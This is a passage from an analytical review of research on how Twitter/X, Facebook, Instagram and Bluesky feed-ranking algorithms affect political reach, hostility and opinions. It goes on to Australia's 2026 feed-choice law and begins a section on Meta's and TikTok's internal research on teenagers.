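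All the major parties scored above zero, but the ranked feed would raise almost anyone's reach, even if it didn't favour politics. It included some tweets from accounts that people did not follow, and Twitter's own tests had found that people with the ranked feed spent more time on the site. The differences between parties are therefore more informative than any one party's score.

The audit found no support among elected politicians for the suspicion, held by Tufekci and others, that ranking favours the extremes. In countries where far-left or far-right parties had many legislators, such as Germany, France and Spain, the ranked feed generally amplified those parties less than moderate ones. This doesn't settle whether the feed favoured extreme posts, because a mainstream politician can write an inflammatory tweet and most extremists hold no office.

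The results for American news sites were less clear. Huszár and colleagues used two services that rate the political bias of news outlets. With one service's ratings, the feed amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. With the other service's ratings, the feed amplified the partisan left noticeably less than most other groups. The two services disagree mainly about which outlets belong on the left, so whether a study finds a small bias in the feed can depend on which ratings it uses.

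### One party, many politicians

The right's advantage also disappeared when Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually. Some reached up to five times as many people through the ranked feed as through the chronological one and others reached fewer, but party membership made no detectable difference.

Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and the ranked feed doubles each politician's reach from 10 people in every 1,000 to 20. Party A's politicians have separate audiences in the chronological feed, so the party reaches 20 people. In the ranked feed, 10 people see both politicians, so the party reaches 30, an amplification of 50%. Party B's politicians share 5 people in the chronological feed and none in the ranked one, so the party goes from 15 people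 to 40, an amplification of 167%. Party B gains much more reach than party A, even though the ranked feed amplifies all four politicians equally.

An engineer who looked for a bias towards right-wing politicians in the ranking might therefore find nothing to correct. Twitter said in its announcement that it knew what was happening, but that explaining why was "significantly more difficult", because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. The company would consider amplification a problem if preferential treatment resulted from how it had built the algorithm rather than from how people used it. It said it needed more analysis to decide what to change, if anything.

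That distinction is hard to maintain for a system that learns from its users. If one party's supporters reply more, a model given no information about parties will still rank that party's tweets higher. That ranking results from both the engineers' choice to reward replies and the supporters' choice to write them. Whether it is unfair depends on what Twitter wants the feed to do, and the company had announced no goal for political balance.

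### How good a comparison the chronological feed is

The two groups were not fully separate. People in the holdout group followed others who had the ranked feed, and saw what those people chose to share. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the groups more alike, and that their figures therefore understate the effect of ranking. That is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, without an estimate. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking over the years, so the experiment had partly shaped the feed it was used to study.

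Lum and Lazovich raise a more basic objection. In their simulation, a biased system showed no amplification because the bias had already shaped whom people followed. This objection is weaker here than for most audits. Most outside researchers have to compare two feeds belonging to the same person, whose list of followed accounts may already reflect years of ranking. Twitter's holdout group had never had a ranked feed to influence whom they followed, though they could still have found accounts through Twitter's follow suggestions or through tweets that other people's ranked feeds had made popular.

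A national average can also hide differences between users. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used data from volunteers and found that, for 51 far-left users, the ranking gave about 22% more reach to the far-left accounts they followed. It seemed to reduce the reach of right-leaning accounts among the same users, but the group was too small to be sure. If that pattern is general, a national result showing that the algorithm favours the right is the sum of many personal feeds, most of which may favour whatever their users already like.

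### What users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranked feed gives people what they want, using 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order, without knowing which feed each tweet came from. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

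The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

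People liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's ranking was better than chronological order at keeping people on the site, but worse at choosing political tweets they said they wanted.

This is good evidence that the ranking caused the difference in what people saw, because the researchers collected both sets of tweets for the same person at the same time and only the method of selection differed. But it doesn't show which part of the ranking was responsible. Twitter's formula at the time combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, and Milli and colleagues could not change the weight of any of them. Some of the difference may also have come from accounts the person did not follow, which the ranked feed could include. Finally, people's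 feelings right after reading a tweet may not last until the next day.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. From the roughly 20 tweets collected for each person, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, but hostility towards the opposing party stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. Twitter had chosen half of the 20 tweets for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better.

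### Whether replies are the reason

People often reply to posts because they disagree with them. A ranking that treats replies as a sign of interest will show them more posts like these. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among 715 American users in September and October 2024, after Twitter had changed owners and become X.

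Participants ranked the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model then identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. Unlike Milli and colleagues, the researchers excluded strangers' posts. They measured which posts X's ranking placed in the main feed, and compared the values it favoured with each person's own. On their scale, 1 means the two rankings of values match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

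The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the ranking favoured did not (−0.15). A second study by the same team found a similar gap between the parties, although Republicans scored slightly above zero. The researchers also recorded what people did in the following 24 hours.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
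|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies are the one kind of engagement that does not follow people's values. They were rare, making up about 65 of the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded (6.8%), but according to documentation the company published in 2023, a predicted reply could count 27 times as much as a predicted like. If each reply counted for 27 points and every other action for one, replies would supply 1,755 points and the rest 896, so 7% of the actions would supply two-thirds of the total. This arithmetic shows how a rare behaviour could dominate a feed, although the real formula uses predictions and gives reposts their own weight.

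The evidence that this happened is thin. Those 65 or so replies came from a pool of only 149 people who engaged with anything, and both correlations for replies are close to zero. People can also reply to a post that expresses different values without arguing with it. They can reply only to what they see, so a feed full of disagreeable posts would produce disagreeable replies even if something else had put the posts there.

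A ranking that promotes whatever is popular could also produce the gap between the parties, without any arguments in the replies. The posts that drew the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Epstein and colleagues appear to have estimated how much the ranking favoured each value across all participants, and then compared that single list with each person's values. The ranking favoured posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others, so anyone who puts caring first would seem to have a misaligned feed even if X had learned nothing from that person's replies.

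Epstein and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the reply theory and that it still needs a causal test. Epstein also told 404 Media that there may be more right-wing content on X, which would fit a 2023 experiment that found more conservative posts in X's ranked feed. Stanford University's press release, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper doesn't show this. More than nine in ten of the recorded actions were likes and reposts, and those went mostly to posts that matched people's values.

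X could easily test the theory by setting the weight of replies to zero for a random group of users and seeing whether their feeds came closer to their values. Even a positive result would not explain the 2020 audit's findings, because the company has changed its ranking since then.

Researchers can get around this problem by building the feed themselves. A team including researchers from Northwestern University (2026) did so on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders supply feeds. About 2,000 users received an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one that limited the influence of a few extreme users. According to MediaCat's *Study*, the engagement feed raised the share of political, moral, emotional and group-loyal posts by 37% before the 2024 American election and by 80% after it. The researchers had written the ranking themselves, so they knew that such an effect didn't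 require anything hidden in X's code. The effect probably grew after the election because people changed what they posted and how they reacted. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

### Re-ranking X from a browser

Unlike Bluesky, X does not invite this kind of experiment, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran one there without the company's cooperation. They reported it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarisation means hostility towards supporters of the other party, rather than disagreement about policy.

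Their extension intercepted the feed after X had ranked it and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as a target. The server then returned the feed in a new order. This process added about three seconds to the loading time when a person first opened the feed.

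The team had reason to expect an effect. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) had already turned the same attitudes into a ranking rule, which reduced hostility in a laboratory test with a fixed feed. The team registered its plan for the field experiment in advance, so it could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

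In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day experiment. For the first three days, the extension changed nobody's feed. For the next seven, it pushed the target posts far down some people's feeds and added such posts to other people's, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Before and after, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

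People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues compare its size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. People who saw fewer of the posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

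The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 95% ranges run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second, so the true effects could be close to zero or twice the estimates. The two effects are also oddly similar, given that the first change cut exposure to target posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. If hostility rose in proportion to exposure, the first effect should have been about four times as large. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because the researchers chose ones that agreed with the user's politics, or chance may have hidden the difference.

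Nobody knows how long the change lasted, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Participants used X on a computer, and at least 5% of their feeds had to concern politics or social issues. People who mainly follow sport might hardly react. The experiment also ran in the summer before a presidential election, which is an unusual time to measure feelings about politics.

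The team couldn't see every post X might have shown. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains that outsiders have little access to a platform's inventory, the full set of posts from which it selects. An extension can rearrange the posts X delivers, but it can't retrieve better ones that X rejected. To add hostile posts to people's feeds, the team had to use posts from other participants' feeds.

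### Five rankings on three platforms

A larger and longer test grew out of a competition for researchers with ideas for better feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), named after the competition, tested three of the entries and two of the team's own rankings on 9,386 Americans. The team's extension changed people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds together between September 2024 and February 2025. The table gives the change in an index of hostility between the parties, in standard deviations.

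| Change to the feed | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|
| Move up compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | no clear effect |
| The same, and move down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of each party | no clear effect |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | no clear effect |
| Add news from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

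Together the five rankings reduced the index by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move an average person about one place in a line of 100. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure measures only warmth towards opponents, whereas part of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling less warm towards their own party.

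The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance. If the outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, the chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The result for hostility passed that test but not a stricter one, so it would be weak evidence by itself. It is more believable because all five estimates were in the same direction and earlier experiments had found similar effects. The researchers found no clear change in well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

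The results also show that the experts could only partly predict what their rankings would do. Stray and colleagues designed the news ranking mainly to teach people more about current events, but it did not measurably increase their knowledge. It did reduce hostility, as an earlier experiment with news subscriptions had. Of the four rankings meant to reduce hostility, only one clearly did so on its own. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes.

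The effect on use differed by platform. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. That a group of academics could increase the time people spent on X suggests that its own ranking was not the best possible one for holding their attention. However, the extension measured use only on computers, and the effect on phones could be different. The team's headline, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, fits the results for X better than those for Facebook and Reddit.

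In the same summary, the team called the effects of such a change permanent and possibly compounding, but the experiment supports a more modest conclusion. Hostility was still lower in the last survey, in mid-January, but only 3,739 people answered it, and nobody tested what happened after the extension stopped working.

### What outsiders could do without X

Michael Bernstein, the Stanford computer scientist who was senior author of both the values study and the ten-day experiment, said that until then "only the platforms had the ability to understand and shape" feed algorithms. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) quotes him and reports that his team has released its code. The researchers shaped the feed without needing to understand X's algorithm, because they rearranged its results. A company can do the same to its own feed, whatever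 its model has learned, so difficulty interpreting the model is a poor excuse for not changing the feed.

The experiments are also evidence against the strongest version of the claim that these systems are uncontrollable. Researchers outside X predicted that changing what people saw in a particular way would make them less hostile, and it did. X could go further, because it can see all the posts it could show and can change the feed on phones. But the researchers predicted only the direction of a small average effect. Nobody has shown that a company could choose a level of political hostility and adjust its feed to reach it.

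A company would also have to defend its choice of what to demote. Supporters of both parties responded similarly in the ten-day experiment, but politicians would care more about whose posts were demoted. A platform that reduced one party's reach would face the same question Twitter faced in 2021, but about a deliberate change.

The effect of giving everyone such a feed is harder to predict. Stray and colleagues expect it to be larger than in their experiment, because users who become less hostile would share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. Facebook's 2018 change suggests that these professionals respond to a new ranking, though they became more negative then. They might learn to write attacks that a language model rates as compassionate and well reasoned, which would not show up in an experiment on a few thousand computers.

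## Experiments that switched the ranked feed on or off

The browser experiments tested rankings that academics had designed. Two other teams tested the companies' own rankings by giving some people the ranked feed and others the chronological one. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, switching the ranked feed off changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their politics. On X in 2023, switching it off had no political effect either, but switching it on moved people's opinions to the right.

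### Three months without ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 American election, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to run experiments with outside academics. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) reported the best known in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. From late September to late December, a randomly chosen part of each group got a chronological feed while the rest kept the ranked one.

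People used the apps less without ranking. Participants with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79).

The content also changed a lot, and critics of ranking would have welcomed only some of the changes. On Facebook, the chronological feed had almost half as many uvcivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But it also had more political posts, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Facebook's ranking had apparently been promoting uncivil posts while limiting posts from untrustworthy sources.

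After three months, the two groups did not differ detectably in their hostility towards the other party, their views on issues or their political knowledge. Two related experiments had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, so they saw less political news and knew less of it, but their opinions didn't change. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on attitudes.

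These experiments were large enough that they would very likely have detected a shift as large as the one later found on X. They are good evidence that changing the feed for a few months during an election campaign had little effect on the politics of people who had been on Facebook for years.

### Emergency measures and Meta's terms

During the experiment, after the vote on 3 November, Facebook made a series of temporary emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for these changes. The changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, so it compared better with the chronological feed than it would have in an ordinary month.

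This is a serious objection to the finding about untrustworthy sources. The finding doesn't show that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation, because it comes from weeks when the company was trying unusually hard to do so. The emergency measures also suggest that Facebook could quickly reduce people's exposure to a particular kind of falsehood when it wanted to.

The objection matters less for the finding on attitudes. People were randomly assigned to a feed and both groups lived through the same election, so the comparison is fair for the ranking Facebook used that autumn. Its ordinary ranking might have had a different effect. But the chronological group provides a partial test of whether more misinformation would have changed people's views, since those people saw far more content from untrustworthy sources and their attitudes didn't measurably change.

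A different complaint concerns who controlled the research. Meta paid the project's costs but did not pay the outside academics, who had the final say over what the papers reported. But Meta's staff held individual users' records and ran the analyses, so the academics depended on them to know what data existed. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, considered the research rigorous, but he titled his 2023 assessment "Independence by permission" and advised against using the arrangement as a model.

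### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, avoided this problem by working without the company. In 2023 any user of X could choose between a "For you" tab, which ranked posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow, and a "Following" tab, which showed posts in chronological order. The researchers used the survey firm YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month, and paid them to stay on a randomly chosen tab for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the experiment.

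When the experiment began, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the chronological one. Some people in each group therefore had to switch feeds, while others kept the one they had. The Facebook and Instagram experiment had only switched people from ranked to chronological, so it could not measure the effect of switching the other way.

The table compares the four groups at the end of the experiment. The first political row gives the average share of people's priorities that were issues Republicans tend to consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The next two rows give the percentage of people who held each view.

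| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

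Switching to the ranked feed raised the three political measures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which reduces the risk of singling out chance results. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right, with a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.21. That shift would move an average person about five places in a line of 100 people ordered from left to right.

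Switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on any of these opinions. That group was more than three times as large, so the estimate is fairly precise. The index moved slightly to the right, by 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported uncertainty implies a range of about −0.03 to 0.06. If the ranked feed's influence disappeared when people left it, the index should have moved about 0.12 to the left, far outside that range.

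Switching the ranked feed on or off didn't change which party people identified with or how hostile they were to the other party. Guess and colleagues had also found no change in hostility. Piccardi's re-ranking of X did change hostility, but ordinary ranked and chronological feeds may differ too little in partisan insults to have such an effect.

### Why switching off is not the reverse of switching on

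Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. They began by examining what the ranking promoted, using a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts a participant would see on each tab. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share from news organisations fell the most, from 26.7% to 11.3%.

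People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. The paper's main chart shows 8.0% for people who stayed on the chronological feed and 11.7% for those who switched. The paper describes these figures as the chance of following any conservative account. But the margin of error is too narrow for a yes-or-no measure in a sample of 556 people, so they are probably the average share of followed accounts that were conservative. People who switched the ranked feed off kept much the same mix of accounts.

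The researchers then checked participants' "Following" tabs at the end of the experiment, whichever tab they had been using. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their "Following" tab than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They would have kept seeing those posts after switching back.

A simple formula shows what each switch can measure:

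effect on opinion = d × (ranked feed on now) + k × (lasting changes left by the ranked feed)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. A person who switches from the chronological feed to the ranked one gains both terms, so the experiment measures d + k. A person who switches from ranked to chronological loses the first term but keeps the second, so the experiment measures only −d. On X, d + k was about 0.12 and −d was close to zero, so k accounted for nearly the whole effect. An experiment that only switches the ranked feed off cannot detect k, however many people take part.

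Removing the ranked feed from Facebook and Instagram for three months didn't change users' political attitudes. Most participants had presumably had a ranked feed for years, so it may have affected their politics before the experiments began. It may also have had no effect. Facebook's feed in 2020 consisted largely of posts from friends, groups and pages that people had chosen, so it offered fewer new political accounts to follow than X's did in 2023.

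Other experiments paid people to leave Facebook, which also stopped them seeing the accounts they followed there. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, reduced reported votes for Trump, though by too little to meet the standard of proof its researchers had set in advance. Both results fit the idea that followed accounts affect people's politics, but leaving Facebook also removes everything else on it.

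### How far to trust the result from X

All four experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) considered the work rigorous. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, praised the sample size of nearly 5,000. That total is misleading here, because only the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed could switch the ranked one on. The data suggest that Republicans and independents moved towards more conservative positions while Democrats hardly moved, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few people to compare subgroups reliably.

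The evidence about followed accounts comes from an even smaller group, the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the whole sample, the finding of 60% more conservative posts depends on about 150 people. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to about 100%.

Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, pointed out that people on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but nobody measured traits such as wanting control over what one reads. Because people were switched at random, this self-selection doesn't cast doubt on the rightward shift among these 1,206 people. It makes the comparison with everyone else less certain, since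 people who had always accepted the default might have reacted differently if they had started on the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues say that "initial" exposure to the ranked feed has lasting effects, but most people on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before, because it was the default. If a few weeks of exposure has lasting effects, those people should already have been affected before the experiment. Perhaps the effects fade after a year or two, or perhaps the ranking had changed since those people stopped using it, as Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before the experiment.

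The experiment also did not track the same people through both changes. The researchers infer that new follows outlast the ranked feed because long-time users kept following the same accounts after leaving it. This is reasonable, since unfollowing takes effort. A direct test would put people on the ranked feed for seven weeks and then return them to the chronological one, with half agreeing to unfollow the accounts they had added. If only those who kept the accounts stayed further to the right, the explanation would be hard to dispute.

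The table offers some support for a lasting effect. On all three political measures, the people who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had used it all along, and only the group that stayed on the chronological feed stood apart. But if the ranked feed caused that whole gap, seven weeks of use had about as much effect as years of it, so the effect would have to reach its limit quickly. Some of the resemblance may also be coincidence, since the groups differed in age and education.

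Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, thinks that X's ranking promoted whatever engaged people, which happened to be more conservative in that place and year. He warned that the feed could push people the other way in another country. His explanation is plausible, and it would mean that X changed people's opinions without anyone at the company deciding to. The experiment can't distinguish this from deliberate favouritism, because it measured what the ranking did and not why.

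X's ranking has also changed since 2023. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes an August 2026 post by Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product. He wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more infuriating posts. To counter this, he said, the company had increased the influence of predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold in July. An experiment on today's feed might find a smaller or different effect.

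### What people post

Because of interference, neither experiment could detect whether ranking changes what people post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that it does, and that this effect is separate from persuasion. People who post learn which messages ranking rewards, and the posts available to everyone, including the comparison group, gradually change. The people with chronological feeds in 2020 and 2023 were reading posts by politicians and publishers who had spent years writing for ranked feeds.

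Studies that don't experiment with feeds can have the same limitation. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) followed two large groups of Americans, one around the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is reassuring about direct effects on users. But if ranking also changes what politicians say on television, it reaches people who rarely open an app, and a comparison based on how much people use social media would miss part of the harm.

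Effects that these experiments can't detect need separate evidence, and the evidence on politicians is mixed. The European parties that complained about Facebook's 2018 change said it had made them more negative. Petrova's *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* describes research by Michael Kistner and colleagues on about 7 million posts and 184,000 email newsletters by members of the US Congress between 2009 and 2022. Attacks on opponents drew disproportionate engagement, and the members' language became steadily more partisan. But it also became more partisan in the newsletters, which no feed algorithm ranks. Either politicians carried habits from social media into their emails, or something else was making them more partisan everywhere.

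*Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed more than 3.4 million tweets from the 2020 and 2022 campaigns and found that candidates largely resisted the incentive to choose subjects that drew more engagement. Tweets about divisive matters such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment drew much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly wrote about the economy, health care and other issues that voters cared about. Even those who gained most from divisive subjects raised them no more often than others did. This was partly because each further tweet on a divisive subject brought a smaller gain.

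This is good evidence that engagement doesn't determine what candidates talk about, but it reveals little about their tone. A candidate can write about health care by explaining a bill or by calling the other party murderers, and both tweets would count as health care. The Polish and Spanish parties had complained mainly about tone. Candidates also answer to voters at elections, whereas someone who earns a living from views has less reason to hold back.

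A simulation suggests that social media might have many of the same problems without sophisticated ranking. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam built a small artificial network whose users were language models, with personalities based on real respondents to an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another. The network didn't predict what each user would like, though widely reposted posts were more likely to reach users who didn't follow the poster. The users still formed partisan camps, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more partisan users had more influence.

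Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, and none helped much. Chronological order spread attention more evenly but made extreme posts more prominent. The researchers attribute the problems to a loop between reposting and following. People repost what provokes them, the reposts bring the author new followers, and those followers see and repost more of the author's posts. Following is also central to explaining the X experiment, although there the ranked feed introduced people to the accounts they followed.

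The simulation shows that these patterns can arise without a trained ranking model, so it is less safe to assume that removing one would restore a calmer network. It can't show how much of the real problem comes from ranking, because language models told to act as Republicans or Democrats may behave like caricatures of them.

### Australia's choice of feed

A new Australian law will soon let millions of people choose whether to use a ranked feed, which these experiments decided at random. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The law takes effect in 12 months, according to The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech*. The opposition has promised to repeal it if it wins the election due in 2028.

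The government set out the part about feeds in September, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). Platforms must notify new and existing users and ask whether their default feed should include personalised recommendations. People who decline will see posts from accounts they follow, and can keep that as their default every time they sign in, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The law leaves the choice of default to users, although some reports, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), described the plan as a move to chronological defaults.

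A feed limited to followed accounts also need not be chronological, because a platform could still rank those accounts' posts by predicted engagement. If Australia's regulator permits that, the new feeds will differ from those in both experiments, and the results will be a poorer guide to the new feeds' effects.

Much depends on how many people opt out. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, doubted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that many would, because social media encourages inertia. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 24% of people were using the chronological feed although it wasn't the default. The share is probably lower among people who have to look for the setting, because X made that feed unusually easy to find and the sample consisted of regular users willing to join a study. A direct question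 on the screen might persuade more people to opt out.

The experiments suggest that existing users who opt out of the ranked feed will spend less time in the apps and that their political opinions will change little, at least over the first few months. They will keep following the accounts they followed while the ranked feed was on. Their feeds may change considerably, though not always for the better. On X they might see more news and fewer posts from activists. On Facebook in 2020, people saw less incivility but more material from untrustworthy sources.

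New users could benefit more from being able to decline recommendations. If the explanation based on followed accounts is correct, the choice matters most before someone has followed many accounts. Australia bars children under 16 from having accounts on the main platforms, so many new users will be 16-year-olds who face this choice on their first day. Those who decline would choose whom to follow without the feed's suggestions, though friends and search results would still influence them. This prediction is speculative because it applies a result from American adults on X to Australian teenagers on Instagram and TikTok. Declining recommendations may also be impractical on TikTok, where a new user who follows nobody would have almost nothing to watch.

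Opting out is unlikely to change what people post. If three-quarters of the audience keeps the ranked feed, creators and politicians will keep writing for it, and the remaining quarter will see those posts in a different order. Australian creators also have audiences abroad, where the law doesn't apply.

The law's broader duty to prevent harm may not cover the political effects that these experiments measured. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) analysed the September draft and found little to suggest that the duty would extend in practice to risks to democracy or elections. The draft, the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would still require companies to assess risks before any change that could create new ones, and to record how well they expected their safety measures to work, and why. If these requirements were applied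 to ranking, a company would have to write down its predictions, which regulators could later compare with what happened.

The notifications could also allow an experiment that nobody has yet run. If platforms sent them to some cities several months before others, in random order, researchers could compare whole communities as well as individuals. They could see whether local politicians, newspapers and creators began to post differently where more of their audience had left the ranked feed. Within each city, they could compare new users with people who had used the ranked feed for years.

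## What Meta's and TikTok's internal research showed about young users

Meta and TikTok have spent years studying how their apps affect teenagers, and US lawsuits have made much of that research public. Employees of both companies wrote that many young users felt unable to stop, slept too little or felt worse about themselves. The employees knew much less about which part of the app was responsible, partly because managers stopped or refused some of the tests that could have identified it.

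The fullest account is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which lawyers for six school districts asked a federal court in California to let their cases go to trial. It quotes hundreds of internal documents and sworn interviews, but the lawyers chose the quotations, and many are shorter than a sentence. The quotations seldom include a study's margin of error, and many of TikTok's figures are redacted. Facebook had made a similar criticism of Frances Haugen's leak, calling it "a curated selection out of millions of documents", as Ortutay reported in *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (2021).

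The documents on teenagers mostly describe staff proposing remedies and managers rejecting or weakening them because of what they would cost. Ortutay's article began with a different problem, claiming that "Facebook the company is losing control of Facebook the product".

### TikTok's 260 videos

Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, and journalists read passages of the complaint that the state had meant to black out. According to one passage, a new user reaches what TikTok called the "habit moment" after watching 260 videos in the first week. The complaint says this can take under 35 minutes, Shepparton News' *TikTok aware of risks to teens, court document alleges* reports. That figure assumes every video lasts eight seconds (260 × 8 = 2,080 seconds). At 20 seconds each, 260 videos would take 87 minutes, or about 12 minutes a day for a week.

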